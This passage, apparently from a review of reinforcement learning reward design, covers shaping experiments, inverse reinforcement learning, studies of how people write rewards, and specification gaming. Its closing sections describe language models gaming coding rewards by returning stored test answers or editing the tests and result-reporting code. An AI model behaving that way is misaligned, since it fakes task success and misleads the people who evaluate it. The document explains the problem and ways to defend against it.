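They compared this baseline with two versions that added rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical leg posture. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for how well it met these aims, and the potential version rewarded it for improving on them. In the direct version, with a weight of 2 and γ = 0.99, a robot that stayed at the target height would collect a discounted total of 200 for its height alone. The potential version would reward it for reaching that height but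 give it almost nothing for staying there.

They trained each version ten times. All three reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, and the potential version was only slightly faster. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct version and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

The two versions differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues changed the weight of one shaping reward at a time, from a tenth to ten times its original value. The potential version performed much more consistently. With large weights, the direct version gave up running performance to collect the shaping rewards, especially the reward for staying upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the original weights, the direct version ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, while the potential version ran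 at 0.639 metres. Jeon and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of potentials was making rewards easier to tune.

They used γ = 1 in the shaping formula but kept a discount factor of 0.99 for the learner, because training was unstable without it. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. With the learner's γ of 0.99, the earlier calculation leaves a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ, or a hundredth of the potential, at each step. That is small enough to explain why the potentials still behaved almost as the theorem predicts, but a very large weight could make it large enough to cause trouble.

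### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments give mixed results, even with excellent potentials. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used a broker-trader game with a known exact solution, so the potential could be the true value of each state. The learner used PPO, a common method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. There were five pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used shaping. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. Shaping also made the reward about 75 per cent more variable from step to step.

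One possible reason is that PPO already compares results with a learned estimate of each state's value. Jeon and colleagues, who also used PPO, note that in theory potential-based rewards change neither this comparison nor the resulting policy updates. If so, potentials would help such a learner less than one that starts with an empty table. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful effect.

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping learners within safety rules, found that in a small grid task, automatically generated potentials made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. With another learning algorithm, the same kind of shaping led to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers the best policy for the shaped reward but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it.

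Other researchers have tried to spare designers the work of choosing potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets potentials from a program that relates images to text and keeps improving them during training. This relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, who showed that the 1999 guarantee still holds if potentials change over time.

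The learner can also supply the potential. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Adamczyk and colleagues used the learner's current estimate of each state's value as the potential and reported faster training across a set of Atari games. The pole balancer of 1983 had computed its internal reward from the same kind of learned estimate. Adamczyk's method creates a feedback loop, because the shaping reward depends on an estimate that the learner updates using shaped experience. The 2026 overview suggests updating the potential less often than the estimate, but only as a design idea, not an established solution.

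## What later research found about hand-written rewards, 2000 to 2026

The 1999 theorem covers only rewards that a designer adds to a task reward. Reinforcement learning theory offered little help with writing the task reward itself. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the theory doesn't specify where the reward signal comes from. He considers this an advantage because the same methods then suit many kinds of problem. Matarić had complained in 1994 that researchers seldom discussed reward design. The 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook still has only four paragraphs on designing a reward without a known measure of performance, according to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

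After 2000, some researchers looked for ways to avoid writing rewards by hand, and others studied what designers do when they write them.

### Learning the reward from behaviour

Stuart Russell proposed in 1998 that a program could work out a reward function by observing someone who already does the task well, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which he published with Andrew Ng in 2000, describes the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for the problem.

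A program could also copy the observed actions without using a reward function. Ng and Russell preferred the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Copying a driver's left turn at one junction doesn't help in a different town, but a reward for arriving safely still applies there.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose an observer sees the robot in the five-square corridor always move right. A reward of 1 at the dock explains this, but so does a reward of 0 for everything, because every policy is then equally good. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the dock plus a bonus of 0.2 for each step to the right also explains it. If a designer inferred this last reward and reused it with γ = 0.99, the robot would shuttle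 back and forth next to the dock forever. A reward learned from perfect behaviour can therefore have the same fault as one written by hand. The 1999 theorem shows a further ambiguity, since adding a potential-based reward never changes the optimal behaviour and so cannot be detected from it.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an algorithm that produces a policy nearly as good as an expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and the number of collisions. If the learner's discounted total for each feature matches the expert's, both get the same return whatever the weights are.

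The designer no longer has to set the weights but still has to choose the features. If they leave out the passengers' comfort, a learner can match the expert on every feature and still brake too hard. Someone must also be able to demonstrate the task. Lin could steer his simulated robot into its charger, but Randløv and Alstrøm would have needed someone who could balance their bicycle by choosing a turn of the handlebars and a lean at every time step.

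### A different reward for a limited learner

Sutton and Barto's rule was that a reward should specify only what the learner is to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argued that a learner can do better with a reward that differs from the goal. They separated two functions that designers usually treat as one: a fitness function, which measures how well the learner has done over its whole life, and a reward function, which guides its learning. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness for a particular learner in a particular range of environments.

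They tested this in a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps in them. One corner had food and another had water, and their positions changed from one life to the next. The agent could move, eat or drink. Eating stopped its hunger for one step, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so drinking did not raise its fitness directly.

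The agent learned by Q-learning over a life of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward function led to much higher fitness than any that ignored thirst. The simplest reward, a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that without negative rewards, the agent had no extra reason to try new actions. Koenig and Simmons had found the same weakness in goal rewards when the initial estimates were zero.

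A hungry agent gains 0.04 per step by not being thirsty. The effect of a drink lasts about 10 steps on average, so a drink is worth roughly 0.4, less than the reward for a single step of not being hungry. The reward for being hungry but not thirsty is still negative, so a hungry agent that stays at the water loses a little on every step. Only reward functions that penalised thirst did better than the best one without a thirst term, but performance fell quickly on either side of 0.04. Some of the other reward functions made drinking so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough. The experiment therefore supports adding a reward for a subgoal, but it also reproduces the typical failure of such rewards.

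A later experiment, in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), shows more clearly why a learner's limits matter. An agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait for fish, which are worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy to learn. To fish, the agent must carry a worm past barriers to another corner without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

An agent with fewer than about 26,000 steps in total does better by eating worms. Eating a worm on every one of 26,000 steps would earn 1,040. An agent that first learned to fish would have about 14,000 steps left, and would have to catch a fish about every 13 steps to earn as much. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function that Sorg found gave a high reward for worms and a heavy punishment for fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. For longer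 lives, the best function rewarded fish and punished worms, and the punishment kept the agent from being distracted by worms while it learned to fish. When the rewards were the designer's own values, the agent did not switch to fishing unless it had at least 40,000 steps in total.

Potential-based shaping always keeps the same optimal policies, so it cannot reverse a preference in this way. Sorg points out that this guarantee does not account for the learner. If a learner will never reach the optimal policy, a reward that changes the optimum may lead it to a better result. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis likewise claim that well-chosen internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents.

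In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated evolution produce rewards for learning agents. Singh and colleagues consider this close to their own aims but say it lacked a theoretical framework. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later concluded in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that no sharp line separates rewards for a goal from rewards for activities that help indirectly, such as exploration. In their view, rewards differ only in how directly they relate to success.

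These results partly support the early robot designers' decision to reward subgoals because their learners were very limited. But Singh and colleagues had a separate measure of success and a computer that could test thousands of rewards against it. Testing each of the 3,240 reward functions for a single life takes 243 million steps, or almost eight years at one step per second. OBELIX had runs of 2,000 steps, so its designers had to guess, and the experiments show how narrow the range of good guesses can be. A good guess may also stop being good when the learner changes. When Sorg made the fishing agent take random actions more often, the best reward still favoured worms at longer lifetimes than before.

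### Thirty designers and one small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent. Most were doctoral students, and all came from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. As in 2009, the reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The goal was to keep the agent not hungry for as many steps as possible in 200-step episodes. Participants received $40, and the ten with the best agents got another $10.

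The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the others used a 4-by-4 grid. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the goal itself. This let them tell a wrong reward from incomplete learning, which the designers of the early robots could rarely do.

Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward function that failed in at least one layout, although they had only four numbers to choose.

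One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps from the water, which gives the agent a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again and has to go back. By a rough calculation, the average trip brings a small loss, while staying at the water brings a small gain on most steps. The reward that Singh and colleagues found in 2009 avoided this problem because it gave a value slightly below zero for being hungry but not thirsty.

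Booth and colleagues recorded what the 30 participants said while they worked, and found that 83 per cent chose values by judging how good each state was. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent visits some states more often than others. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. Booth and colleagues consider this short-sighted way of judging states the main cause of the invalid rewards. It also explains why the bicycle rode in circles. Rewarding the bicycle for heading towards the goal is reasonable if one considers a single step, and the problem appears only when one adds up the rewards over a whole lap.

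Almost all participants added rewards for subgoals or penalties for hunger, although every available algorithm could learn from the goal alone. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule by adding an exploration bonus, like the one in Sutton's 1990 mazes, in one of their textbook's examples.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Another, less obvious problem with trial and error is that the final reward function may suit the learner it was tested on and fail with a different one. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trying out versions on a learner.

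Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, changing one setting at a time, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ignoring ties, a reward function that did better than another at one value of γ also did better at the other about 54 per cent of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

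Chance explains some of this, because each result was an average of only ten agents and many of the reward functions were poor ones whose order hardly matters. But some of the differences were real. One reward function gave the agent −1 in every state except when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, when it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs at each setting, its average score was about 12,600 with γ = 0.99 and about 94,300 with γ = 0.8, out of a possible 400,000.

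They also tested 107 of the participants' reward functions with four learning algorithms, and again most of the rankings were unrelated to each other. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward function gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Balch had similarly found in 1999 that his robots eventually did as well with rewards for deliveries alone as with shaped rewards.

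Many participants had tried a better reward function and abandoned it. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them, an earlier attempt did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. The test was severe, because the researchers replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings, and counted a final reward function as overfitted if any earlier attempt beat it by a large margin with any of the three algorithms. Still, it shows that a reward function chosen in this way may not work for anyone else.

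Lin tuned his food reward on one type of agent, then used it to compare different types. The results of Booth and colleagues suggest that this may have favoured the type he tuned it for.

Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. Researchers can then change the learning reward as often as they like and still compare algorithms by the task reward. The study covers only one simple task with a known goal, and an hour is much less time than researchers usually spend designing a reward. With more time, designers could think more carefully, but they could also fit the reward more closely to one algorithm.

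### Published rewards for automated driving

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions that had already passed peer review. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars, and studied ten of them in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They developed eight checks that a designer can make without training a learner again:

| Problem | What they found |
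|---|---|
| Shaping without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and another 2 arguably did |
| A worse trip gets a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
| Loopholes that the learner finds | No blatant ones, but one car kept to the middle of the track at the cost of a better path |
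| A missing outcome, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 papers for which the authors described the process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues count failing any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward function, and failing any of the others as a warning.

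The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for a trip of one kilometre, spread evenly over the distance, and −3 for a crash. The car that crashes halfway has a return of 5 − 3 = 2, and the parked car has a return of 0. A learner choosing between these two would drive off and crash.

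A larger penalty corrects the order, but the third check shows that it has to be very large. With a penalty of 25, a crash halfway gives −20. Driving is then worth as much as staying parked if two trips in three succeed, since 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, and the car covers 2.5 kilometres per crash. To require 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the penalty at 1,000,000. Even under the strictest of the published reward functions, driving was worth as much as staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times the one Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The same kind of calculation determined how much risk Lin's survival agent should accept for a last piece of food.

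These results need some caution because one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where safety standards for real roads do not apply. Knox and colleagues also calculated returns without discounting, while nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting is unlikely to fix reward functions like the one in the example, because it reduces a later crash penalty more than the rewards for earlier progress.

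A designer might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a car that is still learning crashes constantly, so a huge penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or openly treating the small penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Skinner had similarly raised his standard for the dog.

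The check for shaping shows that the 1999 theorem had little influence on this field. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping their distance and steering straight ahead. One penalised every change of lane, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight stated which rewards defined the task and which were shaping, a distinction designers must make before they can use the theorem, and none discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

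No published reward function made a car drive in circles. Knox and colleagues think trial and error may explain this, because a designer who sees a car circling will change the reward before publication. An error is harder to notice when the reward favors crashing over staying parked, because a car that is learning crashes anyway. If the same was true in the 1990s, researchers remember the conspicuous failures, and subtler errors may remain in the reward functions they published as successes.

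### The 1998 examples in safety research

From about 2016, researchers who worried about more capable AI systems began to collect cases of misbehaving learners. Many use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores well on a reward function without achieving what the designer wanted, and others call it specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that both terms unfairly blame the learner, because it has correctly maximised a flawed reward.

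*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, is an early statement of this concern. Knox and colleagues take two warnings from it. The first is that rewarding behaviour that merely tends to accompany success can backfire when a learner pursues that behaviour strongly. The second is that leaving an outcome out of the reward function amounts to treating it as unimportant. The first warning applies to the bicycle, since riders who reach a goal usually head towards it.

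Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind keep a public list of specification gaming examples. In an article on the subject, DeepMind (2020) attributed such behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". This explanation is only partly established for the bicycle, because the program may also have failed to learn the best policy for its reward. The soccer robot story cannot settle the question either, because nobody has found a published experiment behind it.

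Some retellings are close to what happened. Sorg's account of the bicycle matches the designers' own, including the missing punishment for riding away from the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a general version, in which an agent moves in circles to collect a reward for progress and never reaches its goal. Both attribute the failure to a reward for progress, whereas Parr attributes it to a reward for balance.

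Lists of failures cannot show how common failures are. Booth and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and DeepMind's article as part of the evidence that most people design rewards badly. Their own experiment is better evidence because they counted everyone who took part, including the 14 who succeeded.

### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, programs do more of the reward design. Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a method in which an expert adapts the rewards to the learner's current policy, as an animal trainer would. The expert must already know the optimal policy, so the method has the same limit as Laud's ideal shaping reward. In another method, the learner designs its own extra rewards during training and needs no expert.

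Designers can also have a language model write the reward function. This saves labour, but the model can make familiar errors, such as the repeated bonuses that *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns about. If a program writes many reward functions, trains a learner with each and keeps the best, it automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied. They warn that automated methods may miss better combinations of reward and algorithm if they settle on the reward before adjusting the algorithm. The program also needs a score to choose between reward functions, and a person still has to decide what that score measures.

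Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to write programs. The reward may depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. Suppose there are ten tests and the model receives a reward of 1 if its code passes them all. Code that recognises the ten inputs and prints ten stored answers receives the same reward as code that solves the problem. As with the bicycle, the designer has rewarded something that usually accompanies success but that the learner can produce without succeeding.

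The bicycle's reward for reaching the goal was sound, but the added reward for progress caused trouble that a potential-based reward would have prevented. In the coding example, however, the task reward itself is wrong, so using stored answers would remain one of the best policies even with a potential-based reward added. The model also doesn't need to repeat a loop to exploit the reward, because a single reward at the end is enough.

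Language models can also have more influence over how their success is measured. OBELIX could drive up to a wall for a reward, but it could not change its sonar. A model that can edit files may be able to change the tests or the program that reports the results, if the designer leaves these within its reach. Mistakes can be harder to see than a bicycle riding in circles, because code that returns stored answers looks correct until someone runs it on a new input. When the reward is faulty, a more capable learner can do worse on the designer's real goal. In some experiments, the learner's behaviour changed abruptly and its performance on that goal fell sharply once its capability passed a certain level.

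As a precaution, designers can keep some tests out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model, much as Lin judged his agents by the food they collected in new environments. A model that has only stored the answers to its training tests will fail these. But if designers keep changing the training reward until the score on the held-out tests improves, they are again fitting a reward to a measure by trial and error, and they need new tests to find out whether the model has learned the task.
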